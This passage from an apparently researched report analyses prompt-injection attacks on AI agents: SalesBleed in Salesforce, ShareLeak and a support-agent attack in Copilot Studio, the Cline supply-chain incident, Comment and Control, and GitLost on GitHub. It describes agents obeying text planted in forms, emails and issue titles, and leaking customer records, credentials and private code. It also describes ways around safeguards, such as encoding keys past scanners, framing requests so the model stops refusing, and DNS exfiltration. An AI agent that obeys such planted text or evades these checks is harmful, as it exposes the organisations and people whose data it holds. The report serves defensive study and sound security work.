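PipeLeak avoided the list of trusted addresses, but the next attack, SalesBleed, defeated that list. Zenity Labs, the research team of a third agent-security company, published SalesBleed on 24 September 2026. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes planted text that again arrived through a Web-to-Lead form. The attack had the agent look up company names and deal sizes, then sent them out in DNS queries, which computers make to look up a domain's records. This got around the control that removes untrusted links from an agent's output. Zenity reported the flaw in June, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August.

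Zenity says an attacker could have used the text to request anything the agent's search tool could reach, which in a typical set-up includes accounts and contacts. That seems right, although in its test Zenity requested only the names and deal sizes.

Poireault calls the attack "zero-click" and says it needed no interaction from the victim. Nobody had to click a link, but the planted text stayed in Salesforce until an employee asked the AI to process the lead, as Antipov (2026) explains in the Russian report *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*. The employee did nothing careless, so training staff to avoid suspicious links wouldn't have helped.

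The same weakness could also harm the company's own staff. 三村 (2026), in the Japanese report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, writes that an outsider could make the agent post phishing messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, to trick staff into giving up passwords or other secrets. Staff would probably trust a post from their company's own agent more than an email from a stranger.

Noma, Capsule and Zenity all submitted their text through the same public form but extracted the data in three different ways. The 2025 repair fixed what Salesforce said it would fix about ForcedLeak, but it didn't solve the general problem, because an agent that follows a stranger's text will use whatever means of sending data it still has. We can't tell from these cases whether the attack is becoming harder, because none of the accounts gives a success rate and the teams were specialists who may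 have needed many attempts.

### Microsoft's form, and a warning that stopped nothing

Capsule found a similar flaw, ShareLeak, in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. The outsider filled in the comment field of a public form connected to SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists. An agent that processed the form looked up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers in other SharePoint lists and emailed them to the outsider through Outlook.

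VentureBeat reports that Copilot Studio added the form's text directly to the agent's standing instructions without sanitizing it. The planted text was written to look like part of those instructions. Most of the agents in earlier sections at least received outsiders' text separately, as tool output. Microsoft could fix this fault by keeping the form's text separate from the instructions, although the model might still obey it.

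Microsoft's safety software flagged the request as suspicious, but the system carried on without waiting for anyone to respond, and the data left anyway. Microsoft's data-loss controls, which should stop confidential information from leaving a company, took no action because the agent had used an approved email tool.

Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026. VentureBeat's article describes data leaking during Capsule's tests, before the patch, though its headline could suggest that the leak continued afterward. CSO Online says that Microsoft made the change on its own systems and customers didn't need to do anything. None of the coverage explains what Microsoft changed, so it's unclear whether it separated the form's text from the instructions or just got better at blocking text like Capsule's.

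Microsoft also gave the flaw an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The entry, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), classes the flaw by its result rather than its cause. Salesforce had published no entry or advisory for PipeLeak by 15 April. An entry matters less when customers have no patch to install, but without one they may not know to check whether they lost data earlier. VentureBeat advises them to examine the period from 24 November to 15 January. They should probably start earlier, because Capsule found the flaw on 24 November and an outsider could have found it before then.

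*Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes findings from Capsule's research, although its title suggests real thefts. None of the coverage of these form attacks identifies a company that lost data to a criminal.

### A support request with an employee's access

Support agents can be easier to attack than sales agents, because they often start work as soon as a message arrives. In 2025 Zenity demonstrated this in Copilot Studio with a copy of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, says that Microsoft had presented McKinsey's agent as an example of what businesses could do with the product. The agent searched internal documents and data systems to answer customers without human help.

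Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that any email could start the agent. Zenity emailed planted text to its own copy, and the agent replied with complete customer records from Salesforce without any employee having to ask about the message. An outsider could therefore choose when to attack and see from the reply whether the attack had worked. This makes the planted text much easier to improve than text in a lead, which may sit unread for weeks.

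A customer who writes to a support desk is normally entitled to information about their own account. The employee who answers can look up every account, and the company relies on that employee to share only what the customer should have. Zenity's agent had the employee's access, but the customer's message controlled how the agent used it. Carter Rees, an executive at the company Reputation, told VentureBeat that such a model becomes a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing its own.

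Approving the recipient would help less here than in the PipeLeak attack, because the person who sent the email is the person a support agent should answer. The company would have to check what the reply contained or limit what the agent could look up. For example, it could give the agent access only to the account of the customer who wrote, if it could reliably identify that customer.

Zenity attacked a copy of McKinsey's agent, so its test shows that someone could build a dangerous agent with Copilot Studio by following a published example. It doesn't show that McKinsey's own agent would have disclosed anything, since McKinsey may have added protections that the copy lacked. Zenity's remark that even the biggest companies are still vulnerable goes further than its test. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) is a useful outside opinion because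 its author, who is openly suspicious of overhyped security research, still calls the report sobering.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical and issued a fix within two months of Zenity's report. In an account republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Zenity says its planted text no longer worked after the fix. Its tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added classifiers, models that try to recognise prompt injection, but Zenity also says that Microsoft blacklisted its specific text. A classifier might catch some new attempts, whereas a blacklist, like Sentry's filter for Tenet's string, stops only known wording.

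Either way, Microsoft had tried to keep planted text from reaching the agent, which Salesforce's fix for ForcedLeak did not do. But several months after Microsoft's fix, Capsule found ShareLeak, a flaw in the same product that let attackers plant text through a form instead of an email.

Zenity presented a set of attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. One of them used altered tickets in Jira, Atlassian's issue tracker, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*. When Cursor read the tickets, it leaked API keys, which give programs access to a service. If a company copies customers' complaints into Jira for its developers, an agent with a developer's access can end up reading what a customer wrote. Restricting the support agent wouldn't prevent this, because the developer's agent reads the ticket separately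 and has its own permissions.

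## An issue title and a compromised package: the Cline incident of February 2026

Researchers carried out the attacks on Salesforce, Microsoft, Sentry, Cloudflare and Datadog as demonstrations. In February 2026, someone outside the company Cline published an unauthorised version of its AI coding tool, also called Cline. They used a stolen credential, probably obtained by writing a bug report for an AI agent to read.

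### Why Cline had an agent read new issues

Cline is an open-source agent that works inside code editors such as VS Code, where it edits files and runs commands for a programmer. Programmers install its command-line version, the Cline CLI, from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. By early 2026 the company behind Cline had announced five million installations across editors.

Cline keeps its code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue to report a bug. On 21 December 2025 the maintainers added an agent to sort new issues and reply to them. They wanted to reduce their workload, according to *Clinejection*, the disclosure by the security researcher who reported the flaw (Khan, 2026). Each new issue started Claude Opus 4.5 on a machine run by GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. The agent could search the web, edit files on that machine and run any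 command. Cline had set it to respond to every GitHub user, including people with no permission to change the code.

According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the agent could read the project's code and write on issues, but not change the code. Khan says the only secret it could reach directly was the key for using Claude. But an outsider who could steer the agent could make it run a program they chose.

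The job inserted each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, much as Copilot Studio did with text from a form. Khan tested planted text on a copy of the project, and the agent followed it in every attempt. The disclosure doesn't include the number of attempts.

### From sorting issues to publishing releases

GitHub Actions gives a project's jobs shared storage, called a cache, so that they can reuse files instead of downloading them again. Cline's issue agent shared this cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An outsider's program on the agent's machine could therefore replace files that the release job would load later. The release job would run the altered files with access to the publishing credentials, so the outsider could steal the credentials even if the agent had no access to them.

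Cline's job for publishing ordinary releases didn't use the shared files, but anyone with the credentials for the nightly test version could still publish an ordinary release. The two stores for editor extensions tie a credential to the publisher, so the nightly credential also worked for ordinary releases. On npm, nightly and ordinary releases belonged to the same package.

The release job could reasonably trust the stored files as long as outsiders couldn't control any job that wrote them. Once outsiders could steer the issue agent, they could also write to the storage through it. Someone checking only the agent's GitHub permissions would have missed this.

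*The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (Khan, 2024) had described the weakness in the shared storage in May 2024. Khan had already used it to show that an outsider could obtain the credentials for publishing two websites for Angular, a popular web framework.

### Unanswered reports and an incomplete fix

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. Khan wrote again on 8 January, contacted Cline's chief executive on 18 January and sent a last email on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the flaw on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

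By then, someone else had tried the attack. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), an investigation that used an AI forensics tool, found that an unknown account had opened an issue containing planted text in Cline's real project on 28 January. The account closed the issue about five minutes later and changed its title to "user error". It opened and closed more test issues over the next three days.

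The planted text closely matched Khan's own. *Incident 1680* in the AI Incident Database records that Khan avoided testing on Cline's systems, but Khan confirmed to Bargury that the copy used for testing had been public. Anyone watching Khan's GitHub activity could have found both the flaw and text that exploited it. A private copy would have been safer, but Cline had already had Khan's report for 27 days when the attacker's issue appeared.

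Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way. Khan had published a tool for demonstrating attacks on shared storage, and recognised the failures as a sign of its use.

On 10 February Cline told Khan that it had replaced the relevant credentials. The same day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have still-working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX, one of the extension stores. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier credential and found no unauthorised releases up to 9 February, and that users did not need to do anything.

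The npm credential still worked because Cline's staff had deleted the wrong one. They then checked a page that was supposed to list the organisation's active credentials, but it omitted the exposed one and showed none. After the unauthorised release, Cline told Khan that it should have investigated the warning more carefully instead of treating the replacement as complete.

### The release of 17 February

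At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the credential to publish version 2.3.0 of the Cline CLI. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), a copy of Cline's security advisory in a public database, says the only change was an added step that installed OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source AI agent that runs on a user's own computer. The release didn't affect Cline's editor extensions.

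StepSecurity, a company that monitors software packages, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Likhith (2026) explains in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that someone had published it manually from a user account, and that it lacked the signed record of origin found on Cline's legitimate releases. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later, about eight hours after its release. Deprecating a package warns people against it but doesn't delete it, and the file was still available when Plate (2026) examined the release in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*. Cline also revoked the right credential.

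StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads. That seems roughly normal, since Plate's figure of 418,545 downloads over the 30 days to 17 February averages about 4,650 every eight hours. The number of people affected is unknown, because automated systems also download packages and one person may do so several times. But the release reached working computers. The Hacker News quotes Microsoft's security team as seeing a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

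Likhith considers OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install, because it can run commands and read secrets, and its background service keeps running after a restart. Plate says the attack was closer to a prank and points out that the release neither installed nor started that service. Plate's assessment seems more accurate for this incident, because it describes what the release did rather than what OpenClaw can do once it is running. Cline rated the severity as low in its advisory and found no evidence that users' data had been exposed.

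The harm was therefore mild. An unknown number of people got a powerful program they hadn't asked for, but no safeguard prevented anything worse. Whoever held the credential could have published a version that stole passwords, and it might have been available for much of those eight hours.

Khan's warning about millions of developers concerned the editor extensions, many of which update automatically. Cline had successfully replaced the credentials for those extensions after the disclosure, so the old ones were no longer a risk on 17 February. Someone may have held working copies for more than a week before the replacement, although Cline's audit found no sign that anyone had used them.

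### What connects the issue to the release

Only some of the links between the planted text and the unauthorised release are confirmed.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title could make the agent run outside code | Khan did this on a copy, and Cline accepts that the flaw existed | Confirmed |
| Someone planted such text in Cline's real project | Bargury recovered the deleted issue from a public archive | Confirmed |
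| The agent obeyed the text | Nobody has published a record of the agent's run | Inferred |
| Someone altered the shared build files | Nightly jobs failed in a way typical of Khan's tool | Inferred from strong evidence |
| The nightly job exposed the npm credential | The job held that credential, and someone outside Cline later used it | Inferred |
| That credential published version 2.3.0 | Cline identified it | Confirmed |
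| The issue's author published the release | The motive and methods seem consistent | Inferred from weak evidence |

Some accounts make stronger claims. The Hacker News says that Khan's scenario is "exactly what happened". *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, Bargury's first note on the case, calls the January issue the confirmed entry point. Khan, however, called the issue agent the most obvious route but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. Cline's post-mortem explains how an attacker could have taken the credential but does not show that anyone did it that way.

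The chain is still probably right. The planted text, the failed jobs and the stolen credential are consistent in timing and method, and nobody has proposed another route. Cline could settle much of the remaining doubt by publishing the agent's log for 28 January, if it still has one.

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says someone exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. But Cline had removed the agent by then, so whoever published the compromised package must have used a credential stolen earlier. The disclosure therefore didn't enable the theft, though it may have influenced when the thief used the credential.

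Bargury thinks the attacker was probably someone who looks for security flaws for rewards. The account had recently attacked a test project run by New Relic, a monitoring company, and the Cline release did little damage. The anonymous email also fits if the same person sent it. However, a researcher demonstrating a flaw would not normally install software on strangers' computers. *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a record of Bargury's investigation, includes a draft report with the question of whether a different person obtained the stolen credentials and published the release.

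### What Cline and GitHub changed

On 9 February Cline removed the issue agent and its automated code reviewer, and stopped its release jobs from using shared files. It called its slow response to Khan unacceptable and promised to deal with security reports promptly.

After the unauthorised release, Cline said it had moved npm publishing to a system that issues a short-lived credential for each job. GitHub says in *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) that nobody can steal or reuse these credentials. Likhith and Plate both found that Cline had already used this system for earlier releases, and Plate concludes that Cline had left the older kind of credential enabled. The useful change was therefore probably disabling the older kind, which would have blocked the release on 17 February. An intruder who controlled the release job while it was running might still be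 able to publish through it.

In June 2026, GitHub made the main branch's stored files read-only for jobs that people without permission to change the code can start (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). GitHub's examples are comments on issues and certain proposed code changes, but the rule seems to cover newly opened issues too. That would block the path from Cline's issue agent to its release job, even if the agent still obeyed planted text. GitHub made the change about two years after Khan first described the weakness. It also gave projects more control over who can start automated jobs.

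### Would this have happened with a human sorting issues?

If a maintainer, rather than an AI agent, had read the issue, the attack probably would not have worked by this route. A maintainer could have read the title on GitHub's website without running anything, and would probably have found the request in it strange. Even if the maintainer had complied, the program would have run on their own computer, not on a machine connected to the shared storage. It might have found other valuable credentials there, but the attacker would have needed a different way into the nightly release. The issue was also open for only about five minutes, during the evening in the United States, so a maintainer might never have seen it.

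Cline wanted to save its maintainers' time, which an ordinary program might also have done. A simple script that labels issues by keyword would ignore a request to install something. But badly written scripts can also run text from outsiders as code. The attempt on New Relic's test project exploited such a flaw through the name of a code branch, with no language model involved.

The rest of the attack relied on ordinary build-system weaknesses. In December 2024 attackers added cryptocurrency-mining code to Ultralytics, a popular Python package, by altering shared build files (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*). They later published more malicious versions using credentials they had already stolen. In May 2026 an attacker used the same kind of weakness against TanStack, a collection of web development tools, and published 84 malicious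 versions of 42 packages, according to Hive Security. Carta (2026), in *TanStack Compromised*, says the attack began with an ordinary-looking proposal to change the project's code.

With the agent in place, an outsider could get into Cline's build system by writing a persuasive sentence. Khan says that such systems could previously be reached only through code contributions, a compromised maintainer or established attacks on the build process. Having a human sort the issues would have closed the route through the agent, but the nightly job would still have trusted files that other jobs could change, and its credentials would still have worked for ordinary releases.

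## Agents that read public GitHub issues: tests across vendors

Like Cline, thousands of GitHub projects use ready-made components from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or GitHub to run a model or an agent on whatever people post there. In 2026 researchers published attacks on agents from three of these companies, and a survey of projects found risky set-ups involving components from each of the four.

### What an account tells the owner

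Every issue on GitHub has a named author, although anyone can open an account. GitHub also records how the account relates to the project, such as whether it is allowed to change the code, and an automated job can check this before it starts an agent. Sentry has no similar information to check when a browser sends it an event.

Public issues also give an attacker information that telemetry doesn't. An agent on GitHub often replies in public, which shows the attacker that it has read the issue, while someone who sends a false crash report normally can't tell whether an agent has read it. The file that configures the agent is public too, as Microsoft points out, so an outsider can learn which tools the agent has before posting an issue.

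### How a post starts an agent

A project that uses GitHub Actions keeps files called workflows, which list automated jobs and the events that start them. An event can be a new issue, a comment or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). When one occurs, GitHub starts a temporary machine and runs the job. If the job includes an agent, the workflow often inserts the issue's title and text into the agent's prompt, next to the maintainers' instructions.

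Here the outsider's post starts the agent, so no maintainer has to do anything. An email started Zenity's copy of the McKinsey agent in much the same way. In the Sentry attack, by contrast, the outsider had to wait for a developer to ask about errors.

The machine that runs the agent may hold an API key for the model, a token for acting on GitHub, and passwords for other services. By default, GitHub withholds these secrets when an outsider submits a pull request from their own copy of the project, although some projects override this. The danger of pull requests was clear long before agents, because they can contain code that the job will run. An issue contains only text, but a job that starts in response to one can receive secrets, as Cline's did.

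### Comment and Control

*Comment And Control* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks that made agents from three vendors reveal credentials. Guan, a security researcher, began with an Anthropic product, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on agents from Google and GitHub. The name plays on "command and control", the term for the servers that intruders use to direct machines they have taken over. These attacks needed no such server because both the instructions and the credentials passed through GitHub.

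Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. It inserted the pull request's title directly into the prompt, put no limit on the agent's tools, and gave the agent's commands access to the job's credentials. Guan planted commands in a title, and the agent ran them and posted the output, including an Anthropic key and a GitHub token, as a security finding in a public comment. The same output went into the job's log, where few people would notice it.

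Google's Gemini CLI Action runs the Gemini model on GitHub issues. The researchers planted text in an issue's title and comments, some of it disguised as a trusted part of the prompt, and the agent published its own Gemini key in a comment.

GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack, because it works on an issue only after someone assigns the issue to it. The researchers hid the planted text in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display but the agent receives. A maintainer could read the issue carefully, see an innocent request and assign it, so human review would have been a weaker safeguard than in the Cline case.

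GitHub had also protected the Copilot agent in three ways that didn't depend on the model. It removed credentials from the environment in which the agent ran commands, scanned the agent's changes for secrets before publishing them, and limited the agent's network connections with a firewall. Guan got past all three. The credentials were still elsewhere on the machine. The agent encoded them so that the scanner didn't recognise them, then sent them out in a pull request, which the firewall had to allow because the agent delivers its work that way.

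Guan gives no success rates or numbers of attempts. The demonstrations show that all three products could leak credentials, but not how often an attempt would work or which product was safest.

The pull-request attack also threatens fewer projects than the other two. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from outsiders' pull requests, which would have left the agent with little to reveal, so an outsider could use this attack only on a project that had overridden the default.

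### How the vendors responded

All three vendors paid Guan for the reports. According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could reach credentials. After Guan showed that it could, Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100.

Anthropic blocked the command that Guan had used. Guan objects that other commands reveal the same information, and recommends allowing an agent only a short list of actions instead of blocking specific ones. Anthropic also added a warning to its documentation that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. The warning is candid, but following it would rule out much of the tool's natural use, since a project has most reason to check code from people it doesn't know.

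Google paid $1,337, and Guan's account doesn't describe a fix. GitHub first closed the report it received as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan then used the agent's code to show that GitHub had designed the credential filter to prevent this problem. GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 in March 2026, and called the problem an "architectural limitation" that it was looking for ways to reduce.

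None of the three companies published a security advisory or an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and none answered questions from Lyons. Guan says some users have set their projects to keep using a vulnerable version. Keeping a component at one version is a sensible protection against a hostile update like the Cline release, but it also blocks security fixes, so these users depend on someone telling them they need one.

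### Attempts in public repositories

In June 2026 Microsoft, which owns GitHub, reported that its researchers had seen people planting text in public projects that use AI agents from several vendors. Microsoft described two attempts but didn't say how many it had seen in all.

In one case, someone put instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, the same part Guan's team had used. Microsoft doesn't report what the agent did with them.

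The other attempt, in a fork (a separate copy) of a major open-source documentation project, got further. A bot there read each new issue and could search and read files and propose changes. Someone posted what looked like a request for a diagnostic feature, and the bot proposed a change that added hidden code to one of the pages. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the page would have sent the attacker the session tokens that keep visitors logged in.

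Microsoft doesn't report that anyone accepted it. Microsoft believes the person was using the fork to test which text worked before disclosing or exploiting the method. The prompt injection succeeded, since the bot obeyed, but there is no sign that any visitor lost anything. If the person also controlled the fork, which Microsoft's explanation doesn't rule out, they were only giving instructions to their own bot.

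### A file reader outside the sandbox

These attempts led Microsoft to examine Claude Code Action, Anthropic's general component for running Claude on GitHub. To guard against planted text, the component ran the agent's commands in a sandbox with credentials removed if a project allowed people without write permission to start the agent. But the agent's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could still reach the credentials.

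In a laboratory test, Microsoft planted text that described the task as a compliance review and got the model to alter the key slightly before writing it out. The alteration kept the model from refusing to reveal the key and kept GitHub's scanner, which looks for known patterns, from detecting it. An attacker would then need a way to collect the key, such as a public comment or a web request, depending on which tools the project had given the agent.

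Finding the weakness took some skill. An AI model searched on its own for an hour and found nothing useful. The researchers found the weakness after they gave the model the product's code and directed its work.

Microsoft reported the weakness on 29 April, and on 5 May Anthropic closed the route Microsoft had found by preventing the tool from reading certain system files. Guan's objection to blocking one command applies here too. The key was still on the machine, so the fix works only if Anthropic has thought of every way to read it.

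### How common the pattern is

In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched for the same pattern across GitHub. They collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 projects, all using AI components published by others. They then built a program that reads workflow files without running them and traces where an outsider's text could go.

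To establish how each component handles text, the researchers first used a language model to record which inputs go into a prompt, which outputs come back, and whether a setting limits who can start the component. It did this for 1,033 components. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these descriptions by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. They also reviewed every component with more than 100 uses.

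The program looked for two kinds of path. In one, an outsider's text enters the prompt of an agent that has tools. In the other, the text enters a model's prompt and an ordinary script acts on the model's answer. OpenAI's Codex project had a workflow with both. It gave each new issue to an agent, and a script then applied the labels the agent chose.

The program found such paths in 881 workflows. In 362 of them, a check on who could start the job would have stopped a stranger. The researchers reviewed the other 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of all workflows. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because they sampled 400 alerts that only other tools had raised and found 13 cases the program had missed.

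"Exploitable" here means that the path was open. The researchers didn't attack the projects, and a model might have refused the planted text. Only 103 of the 496 cases involve an agent with tools. In the rest, the harm depends on what the script does with the model's answer. A script that accepts only a fixed set of labels lets an outsider mislabel an issue, while one that carelessly puts the answer into a command could let the outsider run code. Wang and colleagues count 307 cases that involve running a command or tool, but that doesn't show how many would let an outsider choose what runs.

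The cases are unevenly spread across components:

| Component | Workflows using it | Judged exploitable | Share | Has a setting for who can start it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action (Anthropic) | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Codex Action (OpenAI) | 492 | 14 | 2.8% | Yes |
| Claude Code Base Action (Anthropic) | 227 | 20 | 8.8% | No |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | 244 | 31 | 12.7% | No |
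| AI Inference (GitHub) | 795 | 393 | 49.4% | No |

The two components with such a setting have the lowest rates, which suggests that it helps a lot. But people also use these components for different jobs. AI Inference returns text and has no tools, and many projects use it to summarise new issues, so strangers' text is its normal input. Copying may also have inflated its total. Seven of the 26 cases that drew a reply from maintainers involved a file named summary.yml, so some of these projects may have started from the same template.

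Other people had already reported 153 of the 496 cases, and the projects hadn't fixed them. Of the 343 new ones, the researchers gave priority to 187 in projects that seemed to be in use. They found no private way to report 102 of these, so they asked the maintainers to provide one before sending any details. They reported the other 85 and had received 26 replies when they wrote the paper. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of those cases, and OpenAI and Google had acknowledged one each.

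### Checks on who starts the agent

A project can protect itself by letting only people it trusts start the agent. Anthropic's Claude Code Action has a setting that lets people without write permission start it, and OpenAI's Codex Action has a list of permitted users. Only 21 of the 1,033 components that Wang and colleagues examined offered a control of this kind.

Projects can also write the check themselves. GitHub labels each issue and comment with its author's standing in the project, such as owner, member or first-time contributor, and a workflow can refuse to run for anyone below a chosen level. Of the 881 workflows with a path for outsiders' text, only 56 had an effective check of their own, while 335 had one through the component's settings. Most maintainers evidently rely on what the component provides, so its default matters more than advice to add a check.

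GitHub also has an option to require approval for all external contributors, which holds the job until a maintainer has looked at the pull request. Anthropic recommends this option in the documentation for its security reviewer. The option doesn't cover an agent that starts when someone opens an issue.

A project can't fully use any of these checks if its agent is meant to answer strangers. Cline had opened its agent to every GitHub user so that it could do this, and the workflow in OpenAI's Codex project was open to every user too.

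The checks can also miss a stranger's text when someone else starts the agent. In the Copilot attack, a trusted maintainer assigned the issue, so a check on that person would have passed. To stop the attack, the check would have to cover the author of each piece of text the agent reads, including any comments added after a trusted person opened the issue.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a workflow give the agent only the issue's number and let the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. This improves on what Cline did because it keeps a stranger's words out of the maintainers' instructions. But the agent still reads those words as tool output, which is how the Sentry and Datadog attacks succeeded.

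Vendors have also published insecure examples. Google's official example for sorting issues with Gemini exposed a path for outsiders until Wang and colleagues reported it. GMO Flatt Security found that an example workflow from Anthropic let any external contributor steal a project's GitHub token and take over the project. Anthropic has since fixed it. Maintainers who copied these examples were following the vendor's advice, so it would be unfair to blame the resulting weakness on carelessness.

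### GitLost

GitHub launched its own product for running agents on issues, Agentic Workflows, in 2026. A team writes instructions in ordinary language, and GitHub turns them into an automated job that runs Claude or Copilot. Levi's *GitLost* (Noma Security, 6 July 2026) describes how a public issue made such an agent publish the contents of a private repository.

Noma's workflow started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text, and it could reply with a comment and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma posted an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched an introductory file from a public repository and another from a private one, then posted both in a public comment.

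Levi's description of the attacker as unauthenticated is not quite accurate, because opening an issue requires an account, though the attacker doesn't need any standing in the organisation. Checking who started the job might not have helped, since an automation had assigned the issue, but checking the issue's author would have caught the attack.

The model refused at first, but Noma tried variations of the request and found that adding one ordinary linking word made the model comply. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports Noma's explanation that the word made the planted request look like a continuation of the agent's existing task. Noma doesn't say how many variations it tried, but an outsider could make as many attempts as the project tolerated.

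GitHub had designed the product with planted text in mind. Its security guidance, as Expert Insights summarises it, is to give the agent as few permissions as possible, keep secrets away from it, and make changes through separate "safe output" jobs. To post a comment, for example, the agent has to ask one of these jobs to do it. In its June analysis, Microsoft had recommended the product's design to maintainers as a defence against stolen credentials.

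Most of these measures protect keys and limit the kinds of change an agent can make, but GitLost involved no stolen key or unusual change. The agent had permission to read the private introductory file and to post a comment, and the file's text probably looked like a normal reply.

### Product flaw or misconfiguration

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. In an interview for *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi stresses that the agent could read repositories the attacker couldn't, so persuading it had much worse consequences than making a chatbot say something it shouldn't. Wing Security replies in *GitLost isn’t a bug but it is your problem* that the attacker exploited no software flaw and only convinced the agent to use permissions it already had. Both companies sell security products, and they agree on the facts.

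This setup can reasonably be called a misconfiguration, because an agent that answers strangers in public rarely needs to read private code, and GitHub's guidance advises against unnecessary permissions. Without that access, the same issue would have exposed no private code. Noma ran the test on its own repositories, with a workflow it had configured, so the result doesn't show that any organisation has combined these permissions in practice.

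But the product is still partly responsible. GitHub built Agentic Workflows so that teams without much security expertise could automate their projects by describing what they want, and some of those teams will grant more access than they need. The product allowed an agent that read public issues to read private files too, so the last safeguard against a stranger obtaining the private file was the chance that the model would refuse.

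The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports Noma's view that no code change can fix the flaw. That is a fair description of the model's tendency to follow planted text, but GitHub could still prevent the leak. It knows which repositories are private and could track which ones an agent has read. If an agent has read a private repository, ordinary software could then hold its public comments until a person approves them. Organisations that want an agent to answer public questions from private documents would find this annoying, but they could approve particular repositories in advance.

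GitHub's public response was small. Kiteworks, in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, says that GitHub updated its documentation after the disclosure and that Noma considers the design flaw still present. Forkast also reports the update, and says that GitHub published no vulnerability entry, advisory or statement. The Next Web wrote that GitHub hadn't documented the problem, presumably because its article appeared before the update. The new documentation may help teams setting up a workflow, but a team that already has a dangerous one would have to check the documentation again to find out.

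## What changes in the threat model, and which other systems are affected

The cases so far differ in who could write to the store, what the agent could do, and how the vendor responded.

| Case | Who could write, and by what route | What the agent could do | Harm shown | Laboratory or real | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, June 2026 | Anyone with the public key, directly | Run commands as the developer | Ran the researchers' package | Tests at working organisations | Blocked one string |
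| Sentry's Seer, August 2026 | Anyone with the public key, directly | Advise a coding agent that runs commands | Ran a malicious package | Demonstration | No specific change reported |
| Cloudflare, August 2026 | Anyone, through the firewall's own log | Edit DNS records | Redirected a domain | Laboratory | No specific change reported |
| Datadog, August 2026 | Anyone with the public token, directly | Run commands as the engineer | Exposed cloud credentials | Laboratory | No specific change reported |
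| Operations agents, 2025–26 | Anyone using the application, through its error records | Repair systems as an administrator | Proposed harmful repairs | Laboratory | No vendor involved |
| Security-log assistants, 2026 | Anyone whose request the system logged | Write summaries and verdicts | Played down attacks | Laboratory | No vendor involved |
| Salesforce Agentforce, 2025–26 | Anyone, through an enquiry form | Read customer records and send data out | Disclosed customer records | Researchers' tests | Restricted how data could leave |
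| Microsoft Copilot Studio, 2025–26 | Anyone, by form or email | Search records and send email | Disclosed customer records | Researchers' tests | Patched both flaws |
| Cline, February 2026 | Anyone with a GitHub account, through an issue title | Run commands on a build machine | Unauthorised release, probably by way of the agent | Real event | Removed the agent and replaced credentials |
| GitHub agents from three vendors, 2026 | Anyone with a GitHub account, through issues or pull requests | Reach credentials and post publicly | Published credentials | Researchers' tests | Anthropic blocked specific routes; no fix reported at Google or GitHub |
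| GitLost, July 2026 | Anyone with a GitHub account, through an issue | Read private repositories and comment publicly | Published a private file | Test on the researchers' own repositories | Updated its documentation |

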